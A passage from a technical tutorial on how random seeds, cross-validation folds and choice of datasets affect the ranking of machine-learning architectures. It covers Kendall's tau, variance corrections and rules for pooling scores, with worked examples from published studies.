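|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 87 | 83 | B, C, A |
| 2 | 92 | 85 | 84 | A, B, C |
| 3 | 78 | 84 | 86 | C, B, A |
| 4 | 84 | 88 | 82 | B, A, C |
| 5 | 81 | 86 | 85 | B, C, A |

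B wins on three seeds, and A and C win on one each. If *m* architectures were equally good, the same one would win on all *k* seeds with probability $m^{1-k}$. For three architectures and five seeds this is 1/81, so one architecture winning on every seed would have been strong evidence of a real difference. For two architectures and three seeds it is 1/4, so winning on all three is only weak evidence.

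When a seed has unrelated effects on different architectures, as in Reveron-Fonseca's comparison, there is little reason to match runs by seed, so one can draw one run of each architecture at random and rank those. Of the 125 possible combinations on dataset 1, B comes first in 65%, A in 21% and C in 14%, with ties shared equally. About one in three single-run comparisons would therefore rank another architecture first.

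Counting winners ignores everything below first place. Kendall's tau compares two whole rankings by going through every pair of architectures:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and 0 on average for unrelated ones. B ranks above both A and C with seeds 1 and 4, but the order of A and C differs, so tau for these two seeds is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. Seeds 2 and 3 give opposite orders, with a tau of −1. Averaged over the ten pairs of seeds, tau is 0.07, so one seed's ranking is almost no help in predicting another's. Burzer and colleagues note that tau counts a swapped pair fully even if the two scores differ by a fraction of a point, so they also report the ordinary correlation between the scores, which reflects the size of the differences.

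The third calculation splits the variance of the scores. On dataset 1, the variance of the three architectures' averages is 2.33, and the variance between seeds within an architecture is 11.67 on average. The architectures' share of the total is 2.33/14, or 17%. This overstates their share, because averages of five runs would differ somewhat even if the architectures were equally good. Chance alone contributes 11.67/5 = 2.33 to the variance of the averages, which accounts for all the variance observed between them. On dataset 2, 73% of the variance is still between architectures after the same correction. C's worst run there ties with A's best, so C would come first or share first place on every seed, however the runs were matched.

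On dataset 1, A's erratic runs account for most of the variance within architectures. For B and C alone, the corrected share is 38%, so the calculation is worth repeating with only the serious candidates.

### Image classifiers with unstable rankings

Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent (2019), in *Unreproducible Research is Reproducible*, repeatedly trained eight image classifiers from new initial weights and ranked them each time. The ranking changed greatly between trials on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but was more stable on CIFAR-100. Fixing the seed lets others reproduce the same winner exactly, but the conclusion may hold only for that seed.

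Their main experiment covered ten architectures on six image datasets, with ten seeds each. For each dataset, they randomly drew one run per architecture and ranked the runs, repeating this 1,000 times. Conclusions from single runs were especially unreliable on the easier datasets, where the architectures' scores overlapped most. Tuning each architecture separately, instead of using one published set of hyperparameters for all of them, did not noticeably change the overlap. Some differences were consistent, such as the larger of two VGG networks outperforming the smaller one.

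Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS Evaluation Is Frustratingly Hard*, measured how much a second seed changes a ranking. In architecture search, a program looks for good designs in a large set of possible ones, called the search space. They sampled 32 architectures at random from a popular search space and trained each with two seeds on CIFAR-10. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.48, which means that about 26% of the 496 pairs of architectures switched order.

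The accuracies changed by only 0.13 percentage points on average and never by more than 0.39. This was enough to change the ranking because the architectures were so close in accuracy. A larger sample of 214 architectures from the same space had a mean accuracy of 97.03 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points.

These numbers allow a rough check of how seed variance produces such a tau. For normally distributed scores, two runs of one architecture differ on average by 1.13 times the standard deviation between seeds. A difference of 0.13 points therefore implies a standard deviation of about 0.12, and a seed variance of about a quarter of the total variance (0.23²). The two seeds' scores should then have a correlation *ρ* of about 0.75, and tau should be

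$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho \approx 0.54$$

This is close to the observed 0.48. So even when differences between architectures account for three quarters of the variance, retraining can reverse the ranking in about a quarter of the pairs.

Yang and colleagues also trained another 32 architectures at two depths with the same seed, and found a tau of 0.54 between the depths. They took this as evidence that depth changes the ranking, but it is weak evidence, because retraining with a different seed at a single depth had already changed the ranking at least as much. Tau between seeds shows how much a ranking changes by chance. Before concluding that a new depth, dataset or training recipe changes the order, one should check that it lowers tau clearly below that level.

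### The audit of sparse autoencoders

A language model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, which people can't easily interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as a language or a profession. Nobody knows a language model's true features, so researchers compare autoencoders by indirect scores, mostly from a collection of tests called SAEBench. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined how far these scores can be trusted.

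To measure evaluation noise, Chanin scored a single trained autoencoder five times with different evaluation seeds. Scores on sae-probes, which trains simple classifiers on a few features at a time for 113 tasks, varied by at most 0.2% of their average. Scores on TPP, which switches features off and measures how selectively this damages a classifier, varied by 23% at one of its settings.

In a separate test of retraining, Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka autoencoder, a design that learns features in nested groups. The variants differed only in a setting for the number of nested levels, so they were much more alike than most architectures that researchers compare. Each was trained with three seeds and scored on 34 metrics, many of which are the same test at different settings. The next table shows the number of metrics on which one, two or three different variants came first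 across the three seeds, and the numbers expected if every winner were random.

| Different winners on three seeds | Metrics | Expected with random winners |
|---|---|---|
| One | 9 | 2.1 |
| Two | 16 | 19.1 |
| Three | 9 | 12.8 |

Nine metrics, including the standard version of SCR, had a different winner on every seed. SCR tests whether switching off a few features removes a misleading association from a classifier. If someone had trained each of the four variants only once, the winner on this test would have depended largely on the seed.

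Random winners would have produced even more than nine metrics with a different winner on every seed. With four variants, the probability that three random draws all differ is (4 × 3 × 2)/4³, or 38%. Chanin therefore uses the count only as an illustration. The nine metrics with the same winner on every seed are more remarkable, since chance would produce about two. However, several of them measure closely related things, so the nine results are not independent.

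Chanin's variance calculation also includes changes during training, because the audit scored nine saved copies of each run. Let $x_{v,s,t}$ be the score of variant *v* with seed *s* at copy *t*. The three components are

$$V_{\text{variant}} = \operatorname{Var}_v\big(\operatorname{mean}_{s,t}\, x_{v,s,t}\big)$$

$$V_{\text{seed}} = \operatorname{mean}_v\big(\operatorname{Var}_s(\operatorname{mean}_t\, x_{v,s,t})\big)$$

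$$V_{\text{copy}} = \operatorname{mean}_{v,s}\big(\operatorname{Var}_t\, x_{v,s,t}\big)$$

The variant's share is $V_{\text{variant}}$ divided by the sum of all three. In simulations where all 108 scores were independent noise, this share exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Only seven of the 34 metrics had a share above 0.20. Four were basic measures such as reconstruction error, with shares of 0.39 to 0.78. The others were sae-probes at two settings (0.27 and 0.25) and one score from RAVEL (0.25), which tests whether an edit can change a single attribute of, say, a city without affecting the rest.

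The simulation makes this test too lenient for some metrics, because the nine copies of a run share a seed and so are not independent. If the seed were the only source of noise, the variant's share would be about 0.25 even when all variants were equally good. A stricter test divides $V_{\text{variant}}$ by $V_{\text{seed}}/3$, the variance that three-seed averages would have by chance. With four variants and three seeds, this ratio must exceed about 4.1 to be significant at the 5% level. It is about 10 and 8 for the two versions of sae-probes but only 2.9 for the RAVEL score, whose winner also changed with the seed. The evidence is therefore good for six of the seven metrics and doubtful for the RAVEL score.

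Chanin also calculated Spearman's correlation between the seeds' rankings, which is the ordinary correlation applied to ranks. It was 1.00 for the four basic measures. For sae-probes with two features per task it was −0.07, although scoring one fixed autoencoder again changed that metric by only about 0.1%. The measurement was precise, but retraining changed which variant scored highest. (The minus sign means little, since random rankings of four variants would give a negative average 55% of the time.)

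High agreement between repeated evaluations therefore cannot replace retraining. *Geometric Stability* (2026) ranked 170 trained vision models by a measure that involves random choices, then repeated the ranking with other evaluation seeds. The rankings agreed closely, with a Kendall's tau of about 0.94. This shows that the measure ranks those particular models consistently, but retrained versions could still rank in a different order.

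Getting the same winner on every seed doesn't show that the metric is good. Under one version of TPP, the same variant scored best on all three seeds, even though scores got worse as the autoencoders trained.

### A lead at all 30 checkpoints

*Three-Phase Transformer* (Abu Ayyash, 2026) proposes a language model that splits its internal list of numbers into *N* equal groups and rotates each group by a different angle. The standard version uses *N* = 3. To test this choice, Abu Ayyash compared it with *N* = 1 in models with 123 million weights trained on Wikipedia articles, using perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better.

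With seed 42, the three-group model was ahead at all 30 checkpoints and finished at 16.06 against 16.17. Abu Ayyash then repeated the comparison with two more seeds.

| Seed | *N* = 3 | *N* = 1 | Difference (*N* = 3 minus *N* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 16.06 | 16.17 | −0.10 |
| 1 | 16.24 | 16.11 | +0.13 |
| 100 | 16.21 | 16.01 | +0.21 |
| Average | 16.17 | 16.09 | +0.08 |

The one-group model won on both new seeds, and its average lead was 0.08, with a standard error of 0.09. The 95% interval runs from 0.48 in its favour to 0.32 against it, so the data don't show which version is better.

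The 30 checkpoints all came from the same two runs, so they count as one comparison between architectures rather than 30. A run that gets a lucky start can stay ahead for the rest of its training. At every checkpoint Abu Ayyash compared, seed 42 scored best among the three-group models and seed 100 scored best among the one-group models.

The reversal also weakened Abu Ayyash's theory that larger models benefit from more groups. The theory was based on *N* = 1 beating *N* = 3 by 0.27 in models with 5.5 million weights, while *N* = 3 had won at 123 million. After the extra seeds, the paper withdrew the claim that three is the best number at the larger size. The small-scale result is more secure, because five runs with *N* = 3 had a standard deviation of only 0.046 and even the best of them was 0.17 worse than the *N* = 1 run, although *N* = 1 was run only once at that size.

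*Collapse, Not Invariance* (2026), a study of fake-speech detectors, found a larger reversal. It compared eight training objectives for one architecture, with three seeds each. On one seed, adding a term to the standard objective reduced the average error rate from 0.349 to 0.307, a 12% improvement that could have been published as a success. On the next seed, the same objective gave an error rate of 0.575, the worst of all 24 runs.

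Because the added term barely changed the objective, the difference between 0.307 and 0.575 mostly reflects seed variance. The three runs with the standard objective had agreed to within 0.002, but three runs can agree by luck, so their agreement was not enough to show that the seed hardly matters.

### Twelve leaders that held their places

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared seven forecasting methods on four datasets covering air pollution, a wind turbine, an electrical transformer and road traffic. It measured the error on clean data, the error under the worst of eight simulated sensor faults, and the ratio of the second to the first. Five different architectures ranked first in at least one of the twelve combinations of dataset and measure.

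The leader in each of the twelve results stayed the same over three seeds. Windmann and colleagues repeated the hyperparameter search for each seed, which made this a harder test than changing the seed alone. They retrained only five of the seven methods, since the other two were a large pre-trained model and a method that simply repeats past values. The data split was fixed, so the result does not show whether the same methods would lead on other data. The twelve results are also related, because the faulty error equals the clean error multiplied by the ratio.

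Lower places changed more with the seed. On the air pollution data, the PatchTST architecture had ratios of 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35 on the three seeds, which put it fifth, last and fourth, although its clean error barely changed. The search had chosen between configurations that were almost equally good on clean validation data but differed greatly in robustness to faults. On the seed that put PatchTST last, 14 configurations were close to the best. Four of them had an average ratio of 2.39, and the other ten averaged 1.33. Training the chosen configuration more times would not have solved this, because the search's choice was unstable.

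### How large the gap has to be

Whether a lead holds up under a new seed depends on its average size relative to how much it varies between seeds, so its size in percent is a poor guide. The 12% improvement in detecting fake speech reversed as soon as the seed changed. On the wind turbine data, ModernTCN's clean error was less than 2% below DLinear's, but it stayed lower on all three seeds.

| Comparison | Average lead | Standard deviation of the lead | Ratio |
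|---|---|---|---|
| Three-Phase Transformer: *N* = 1 over *N* = 3, perplexity | 0.078 | 0.161 | 0.5 |
| Transformer data: DLinear over TSMixer, error under faults | 0.0077 | 0.0031 | 2.5 |
| Wind turbine: ModernTCN over DLinear, clean error | 0.0057 | 0.0015 | 3.7 |
| Road traffic: PatchTST over ModernTCN, clean error | 0.127 | 0.005 | 28 |

If leads are normally distributed, a ratio of 0.5 means the leader wins on about two thirds of seeds, so three seeds would give a mixed result about two times in three. With a ratio of 2.5, the leader would lose on fewer than one seed in a hundred. Each ratio is rough because it comes from only three seeds, but the first differs from the others by enough to explain why that ranking changed.

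The same paper can contain both kinds of gap. With seed 42, Abu Ayyash's three-group model had a perplexity 1.25 lower than an ordinary transformer of the same size, a gap about 13 times the standard deviation between the three-group model's seeds. The ordinary transformer was trained only once, so its seed variance is unknown, but its perplexity would have to vary far more between seeds than the three-group model's for a new seed to reverse the order. The evidence for the overall design is much stronger than the evidence for using three groups.

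A changing winner does not prove that two architectures are equally good on average. Suppose one has a win probability *p* against the other. Two independent seeds put them in the same order with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$ and in opposite orders with probability $2p(1-p)$. Subtracting one from the other gives the pair's expected contribution to tau:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 - 2p(1-p) = (2p-1)^2$$

At a win probability of 0.75, the threshold used earlier for a gap that matters, the contribution is only 0.25, and two seeds disagree 37.5% of the time. A test on the averages could still establish such a gap with enough runs, but more runs would not change the chance that a single new seed reverses the order.

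When the winner changes with the seed, the researcher has to decide whether to run more seeds to resolve the gap. If the true difference between *N* = 1 and *N* = 3 were 0.078, the sample-size formula would give about 34 pairs of runs, or roughly 140 hours of training on the hardware Abu Ayyash used. That is a lot of computing for a half-percent difference in perplexity, so it would be reasonable to call the two versions tied and use *N* = 1, which trains about 7% faster.

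A ranking that holds across seeds can still change with the training settings. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Principled Architecture-Aware Scaling of Hyperparameters*, found that rankings in standard architecture benchmarks changed considerably when they adapted the learning rate and initial weights to each network.

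## Pooling runs across cross-validation folds

A ranking that stays the same for every seed may still depend on which examples were in the test set. *k*-fold cross-validation reduces this risk because each example is in the test set of one fold. With ten folds and five seeds per fold, each architecture has 50 scores. But these scores hold much less information than 50 independent experiments would, and a significance test that treats them as independent will too often report a difference where there is none.

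### Why the scores depend on one another

In ten-fold cross-validation, the training sets for any two folds share eight ninths of their examples, and each fold's test examples are also in the training data of the other nine. A few unusual examples can therefore affect nearly every run. Scores from runs within a fold are even more strongly correlated, because all five seeds use the same training and test examples. If the test examples are easy, all five runs score high.

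Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, described this dependence with three quantities. Let *σ*² be the variance of the error on a single test example. Let *ω* be the covariance between the errors on two examples in the same fold, which arises because the same training set produced both predictions, and *γ* the covariance between errors in different folds. For *n* examples in folds of *m* examples each, the variance of the cross-validated average is

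$$\theta = \frac{1}{n}\sigma^2 + \frac{m-1}{n}\,\omega + \frac{n-m}{n}\,\gamma$$

With 1,000 examples and ten folds, the weights are 0.001, 0.099 and 0.9. Even if *γ* is a thousandth of *σ*², it adds almost as much to the variance as *σ*² does. In simulations with linear regression, Bengio and Grandvalet found that *γ* contributed a lot when the dataset was small. When the data contained outliers, it contributed about as much as *σ*² even with 20 examples per fitted parameter.

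### Why 50 runs are not 50 experiments

A common mistake is to put all 50 scores into a t-test as if they were independent, which statisticians call pseudoreplication. Suppose that folds and seeds contribute equally to the variance of a single score. Averaging the 50 runs divides the seed variance by 50 but the fold variance only by ten, the number of folds. The t-test divides both by 50, so its estimate of the mean's variance is a third of the correct value. It would be this low even if the ten folds were independent.

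*Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026), a study of scoring rules for classifiers, includes a pooled analysis as a warning. It had 90 pairs of scores for each base model, but two often came from the same trained run, read in two different ways. Treating all 90 as independent overstated the effective sample size about tenfold. The differences were statistically significant in that analysis, but not when the study counted each experimental condition once.

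### The corrected variance

The usual remedy comes from Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, which appeared as a journal article in 2003. Take *k* scores, or *k* differences between two architectures, each with variance *V* and with correlation *ρ* between any two. By the formula for correlated averages used earlier to plan runs, their average has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d) = V\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

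The researcher has to estimate *V* from the spread of the scores. Luck that all the scores share moves them up or down together and adds nothing to their spread, so the sample variance *s*² is on average only *V*(1 − *ρ*). Replacing *V* by *s*²/(1 − *ρ*) gives

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d) \approx s^2\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\right)$$

The correlation *ρ* is unknown, so Nadeau and Bengio substituted a simple guess. They assumed that the error on a test example depends on that example and on the size of the training set, but not on which examples the training set contains. They also assumed that each split is drawn at random, so that test sets can overlap. Two test sets then have on average a fraction $n_{\text{test}}/(n_{\text{train}}+n_{\text{test}})$ of their examples in common, and this fraction is the correlation between their scores. Substituting it for *ρ* gives

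$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d) \approx s^2\left(\frac{1}{k} + \frac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}\right)$$

In *k*-fold cross-validation the test sets never overlap, so under the same assumption *ρ* would be zero and no correction would be needed. Researchers still use the formula there as a rough allowance for the dependence from shared training data.

For ten folds, $n_{\text{test}}/n_{\text{train}}$ is 1/9. With one score per fold, the factor that multiplies *s*² rises from 0.10 to 0.211, which makes intervals 1.45 times as wide. With 50 pooled scores, it rises from 0.02 to 0.131, which makes them about 2.6 times as wide. Pooling seeds extends the formula beyond its original setting, which assumes the same correlation between every two scores, because two seeds on the same fold have much more in common than two runs on different folds.

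Nadeau and Bengio tested the correction by repeatedly drawing 300 examples from a letter recognition dataset and evaluating two simple classifiers. They set the target false-alarm rate at 10%. The uncorrected test on 15 random splits had a far higher rate, while the corrected test stayed close to the target.

The correction is easy to misapply. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of learned treatment policies for stroke patients, had 15 scores from five folds and three seeds. It multiplied the variance by 1 + 0.25, which widens the standard error by 12%. The formula adds the ratio of 0.25 to 1/15 rather than to 1, so the corrected variance should be 4.75 times the uncorrected variance, and the standard error should be more than twice as large.

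### Testing B against C over ten folds

The following order of operations avoids most of these problems:

1. Train both architectures on the same folds, with several seeds on each fold.
2. Average the seeds within each fold, so that each architecture has one score per fold.
3. Subtract one architecture's average from the other's, fold by fold.
4. Test the *k* differences with the corrected variance and *k* − 1 degrees of freedom.

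Suppose a researcher compares B and C from the invented table in this way, with ten folds of dataset 1 and five seeds per fold. B's average leads on the ten folds are 4, 1, 3, −1, 2, 5, 0, 2, 3 and 1 points, with a mean of 2.0 and a variance of 3.33. Within a fold, the difference between one run of B and one of C has a variance of 5, the sum of their seed variances in the original table. The next table compares four ways of analysing these runs.

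| Analysis | Factor | Standard error | 95% interval for B's lead | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 differences, uncorrected | 0.020 | 0.38 | 1.2 to 2.8 | below 0.00001 |
| 50 differences, corrected | 0.131 | 0.97 | 0.1 to 3.9 | 0.04 |
| 10 fold averages, uncorrected | 0.100 | 0.58 | 0.7 to 3.3 | 0.007 |
| 10 fold averages, corrected | 0.211 | 0.84 | 0.1 to 3.9 | 0.04 |

Pooling makes a borderline result look nearly certain. The two corrected analyses agree here only by coincidence. If the seed had no effect, the 50 differences would be ten numbers, each repeated five times, and the pooled correction would give a standard error of 0.63 instead of 0.84. A large seed effect would make the pooled standard error too large, because the correction would treat variation between seeds as something the folds share. Averaging over seeds first avoids both errors.

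Averaging in the opposite order, over the folds for each seed, gives the same mean lead, but the standard error then measures only how much the lead would change with new seeds on the same data. It would be only about 0.32 for the five seed averages, because each includes the same ten folds. The stroke study used such seed averages as its more conservative check. Its interval is wide because it had only three seeds, and it still leaves out the variation between folds.

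### How far to trust the corrected interval

Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no formula can estimate the variance of cross-validation without bias for every distribution of data. The variance depends on *σ*², *ω* and *γ*, so an estimator has to combine squares and products of the observed errors. If the average error is *μ*, these terms have expected values of *σ*² + *μ*², *ω* + *μ*² and *γ* + *μ*². An unbiased estimator would have to give them weights of 1/*n*, (*m* − 1)/*n* and (*n* − *m*)/*n*. These weights add up to one, but *μ*² cancels only if they add up to zero.

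One cross-validation produces a single average, and the data can't show how far luck common to all the folds has moved it. Dividing the same dataset into new folds doesn't solve this, because the new folds contain the same examples. The corrected formula reflects this limit. *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot* (2026) points out that the term 1/(*k* − 1) dominates when cross-validation is repeated. Repeating ten folds ten times lowers the factor from 0.211 to 0.121, and further repeats can't bring it below 0.111.

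In practice the correction can be too small. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* checked intervals for the performance of three standard classifiers on 1,833 datasets. Ordinary 95% intervals from the folds contained the true value only about 55% of the time, and the correction raised this to about 76%. The ordinary intervals needed to be roughly 1.7 times as wide, but with five to ten folds the correction makes them only 1.45 to 1.5 times as wide. These intervals were for single classifiers. A paired difference between two classifiers removes some of the variation they share, so its interval may be more accurate. *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (2025) identifies cases where a common procedure for such differences fails, and warns against reading much into small differences.

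*Beyond Differences* (2026), which compares methods for predicting how people respond to a treatment, estimated *ρ* instead of assuming it. It measured how much of the variance in the differences came from the choice of test examples and attributed the rest to the training sets, which overlap much more than the test sets. Test examples typically accounted for 88% of the variance for one score and 70% for another. With a random tenth of the data held out for testing in each split, a 70% share would imply a correlation of 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34, far above the usual guess of 0.10. The paper describes its method as conservative, so the true correlation is probably lower.

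Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, found that extra splits can help more than the approximation implies. When a fifth of the data is used for testing, the approximation limits the benefit of repeated random splits to that of a test set five times as large. On real data, they measured benefits equal to those of a test set up to about 11 times as large after only 20 splits. This is compatible with the intervals' poor coverage because they measured how precisely cross-validation scores the models it trained, and left out how much those models differ in true quality.

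*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) also supports *k*-fold cross-validation over random splits. It derives an exact formula for the variance. Random splits add noise because they test some examples more often than others, while *k*-fold cross-validation tests each example equally often. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, the cross-validated score becomes normally distributed as the dataset grows, so intervals are valid if the variance estimate converges to the true variance. This is compatible with the earlier impossibility result, because such an estimate can still be biased for any finite dataset. The theory covers variation in the data and splits but assumes that seeds are fixed or averaged out, which is another reason to average over seeds first.

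The corrected test is therefore a reasonable default, but a *p*-value of 0.04 from ten folds is weak evidence. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a practical guide, warns that the correction "does not create independent data". If B's lead over C matters, new examples would help more than extra seeds or repeated folds.

### Why the best fold is worse than the best seed

Picking the run from the highest-scoring fold is a worse way to choose one trained model than picking the best seed on a shared validation set, because each fold tests its model on different examples. Suppose dataset 1 has 1,000 examples, so each of ten folds has 100 test examples. If all ten models have a true accuracy of 86 percent, their scores still have a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The best of the ten would score about 91 percent on average because its test examples happened to be easy.

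Comparing the best fold of B with the best fold of C has the same flaw, since the two scores may come from different folds. Testing all the fold models on the same examples from the dataset doesn't help either, because each example was in the training data of nine of the ten models. A fair choice requires a separate validation set that no fold used. It is often simpler to use cross-validation only to choose the architecture, then retrain it on all the data.

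### Trading models with quantum layers

Folds can differ so much that they determine whether a method appears to work. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trained, Frozen, or Absent*, compared eleven models that rank 2,000 Tokyo stocks each day. Some contained a small simulated quantum circuit, and others were ordinary networks or decision trees. They were re-examining their own earlier claim that the quantum layer gave better returns.

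Share prices form a time series, so Chen and colleagues used four walk-forward folds instead of ordinary ones. In each fold, they trained on 500 trading days, used the next 60 to decide when to stop training, skipped 20 and tested on the following 125. Successive folds started 125 days apart, so neighbouring folds shared three quarters of their training days. They trained every model with five seeds per fold and measured the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by its volatility.

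Within a fold, the standard deviation between seeds ranged from 0.15 to 1.70, while the overall results of the best and worst models differed by only 0.60. These figures are not quite comparable, because the overall results cover all four folds and average five seeds. But seed variation was also large relative to the differences between models for single seeds over the full 500 days, where the standard deviation was 0.13 to 0.61 between seeds and 0.17 between models.

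Whether a run made or lost money depended mostly on the fold. In the second fold, 51 of the 55 runs lost money, while in the third, 52 of 55 made money. A researcher with only the third fold could have reported a profit for almost any of the eleven models. The team's earlier claim was based on 22 trading days. When they scored the same predictions over 241 days, the quantum model still ranked first, but its Sharpe ratio was no longer significantly different from zero (*p* = 0.07).

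Chen and colleagues averaged the five seeds' returns on each day, joined the four test periods into one series of 500 days, and resampled blocks of days to get intervals for the Sharpe ratios. No model's Sharpe ratio differed reliably from zero. The highest was 0.11, with an interval from −1.09 to 1.27. Averaging daily returns gives the returns of a portfolio that uses all five trained models, and its Sharpe ratio can differ from the average of the five models' Sharpe ratios.

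Paired differences were much more precise when the two models were nearly identical. Two versions shared the same data, folds and initial weights, but one trained the quantum circuit and the other left it at its random starting values. Their Sharpe ratios differed by 0.008. The standard error was only 0.0075 because swings between folds affected both versions equally and cancelled out. The study could therefore show that training the circuit changed the ratio by less than 0.03, though the team chose this margin after seeing the standard error. Removing the circuit made the networks less alike, and the standard error of that difference was 0.12, too large to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

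The team later had to retrain the networks because they had not saved the exact code. The order of the models changed, but the trained and untrained circuits still gave almost the same result.

### When all folds share the same flaw

Corrected intervals describe new data of the same kind as the dataset. To support a broader claim, the folds have to separate the units the claim is about, such as participants. *Adaptive Split-MMD Training for Small-Sample Cross-Dataset P300 EEG Classification* (2025) divided brain recordings by trial, so every fold contained recordings from all the participants. Its results therefore apply to new trials from the same people, as the paper acknowledges. Burzer and colleagues kept each participant's data in a single fold, so they could test how well their networks recognise the activities of new people.

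Cross-validation can't reveal a flaw that every fold shares. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to detect pneumonia in a public collection of children's chest X-rays, using only properties of the image files, such as their dimensions and compression settings. Its balanced accuracy was 0.992 in five-fold cross-validation within the training data but 0.496 on the official test set, where guessing gives 0.5. The training files of healthy and sick children evidently differed in storage or processing, and that difference was present in every fold.

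Vangala and colleagues then compared eight pre-trained image classifiers on the official test set, with three seeds each. In the text, they give the range in AUC between these architectures as 0.026, but their detailed results run from 0.893 to 0.974, a range of 0.081. The discrepancy matters because they claim that the training method had a larger effect than the architecture. Training all the weights instead of only the last layer changed the AUC by 0.044 on average, which is less than 0.081, although the largest change was 0.103.

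Their evidence is stronger for the decision threshold, the predicted probability above which the classifier reports pneumonia. Replacing the default of 0.5 with a threshold chosen on validation data changed balanced accuracy by 0.090 on average, while the eight architectures differed by at most 0.060. A comparison can still be fair if it uses the same rule to choose the threshold for every architecture, but scores from papers with different rules are not directly comparable.

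The training method also changed the ranking. DenseNet-121 ranked first of the eight by balanced accuracy when only its last layer was trained, but seventh when all its weights were trained. Some of this may be chance, since its three fully trained runs had a standard deviation of 0.041. Published studies of these X-rays also differ in how they split the data. One reported 98.8 percent accuracy after pooling the official training and test images and cross-validating on the mixture, which lets a network use the same clues in the files during training and testing.

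## Pooling results across datasets

Even careful cross-validation on one dataset can't show how an architecture will perform on others. Papers that introduce an architecture usually make claims about its performance beyond the datasets they test, and for such claims the unit of replication is the dataset. Training two architectures with a thousand seeds on each of three datasets measures the three performance gaps almost exactly, but gives only three observations of how the gap varies across datasets.

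### Why seeds cannot replace datasets

Suppose the true gap between two architectures varies across datasets with variance *τ*², and the gap between a single run of each has a seed variance of *σ*². With *N* datasets and *K* seeds on each, the average gap has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{1}{N}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}\right)$$

Adding seeds reduces only the variance due to seeds, not the variance between datasets. In the invented table, C's lead over B is −2, 7 and 3 points on the three datasets, or 2.7 on average. The variance of these leads is 20.3, of which seeds account for only about 1. The standard error of the average lead is 2.60. Using a thousand seeds per dataset would lower it to 2.54, while adding three more datasets with five seeds each would lower it to about 1.84. With the three existing datasets, the 95% interval for C's average lead runs from −8.5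 to 13.9 points.

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) set out the approach that became standard. Each method gets one score per dataset, and the sample size is the number of datasets. Using more seeds and folds makes each score more reliable but does not increase the sample size. Dependence between folds does not invalidate the tests, because they use only the variation between datasets.

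In *SpikeProphecy*, the benchmark for forecasting neural activity, recording sessions take the place of datasets. The standard error across its 39 sessions was about fifty times the standard deviation between seeds, although the two figures come from different scores. Five of the seven architectures scored between 0.480 and 0.500 on the main measure, a correlation between predicted and actual activity. *SpikeProphecy* treats their order as only suggestive because the gaps are about as large as the variation between sessions.

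This may be too cautious, because pairing the scores by session would remove the variation that the architectures share. The paper did this when comparing the top five with the other two. LRU, the lowest of the five, led the LSTM by an average of only 0.037 in the correlation for single neurons, but it was ahead in all 39 sessions. The paper reports no such test for pairs within the top five. However, the 39 sessions came from only ten mice in one laboratory, so a claim about new mice rests on fewer than 39 independent units.

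### Five pooling rules on one table

The crudest way to pool the invented table is to sort all 45 runs together. Every run on dataset 1 then ranks above every run on the other datasets, because the worst run on dataset 1 scored 78 and the best run elsewhere scored 77. The ranking mostly reflects that dataset 1 is easier. Averaging over seeds within each dataset before combining the datasets avoids this. The next table shows the results of combining them by five common rules, with and without C.

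| Pooling rule | A | B | C | A, without C | B, without C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 73.3 | 73.7 | 76.3 | 73.3 | 73.7 |
| Normalised score | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Mean rank (lower is better) | 2.33 | 2.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.67 |
| Pairwise win rate | 33% | 33% | 83% | 67% | 33% |
| Elo-type rating (B = 1000) | 1000 | 1000 | 1280 | 1120 | 1000 |

C always comes first, but the order of A and B depends on the rule and, for four of the five rules, on whether C was included.

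The mean score gives a point on one dataset the same weight as a point on any other. If architecture B leads A by three points on one dataset and trails by one point on each of two others, B has the higher mean. Demšar considers such averages meaningless if the scores aren't comparable, but accepts them for related problems, such as records of the same disease from several hospitals. The order of two architectures by mean score doesn't depend on which others are compared, but a researcher can influence it by including one dataset on which the favoured architecture is far ahead.

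A normalised score rescales each dataset, here so that the worst architecture gets 0 and the best gets 1. This stops one dataset with large gaps from dominating, but it makes each architecture's score depend on which others are included. If a useless fourth architecture that scores 50 percent on every dataset is added, the other three move closer together near the top of the scale, most of all on dataset 1, where B won. A then leads B by 0.846 to 0.843.

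The mean rank ignores the size of the gaps, so a lead of a tenth of a point counts as much as a lead of ten points. It suits datasets with incomparable scores, but if the leading architectures are nearly equal, it can turn noise into whole ranks. Its dependence on competitors follows from how ranks arise. An architecture's rank on a dataset is one plus the number of rivals that beat it there. If $p_{ji}$ is the share of datasets on which *j* beats *i*, with ties counted as half, the mean rank of *i* is

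$$R_i = 1 + \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ji}$$

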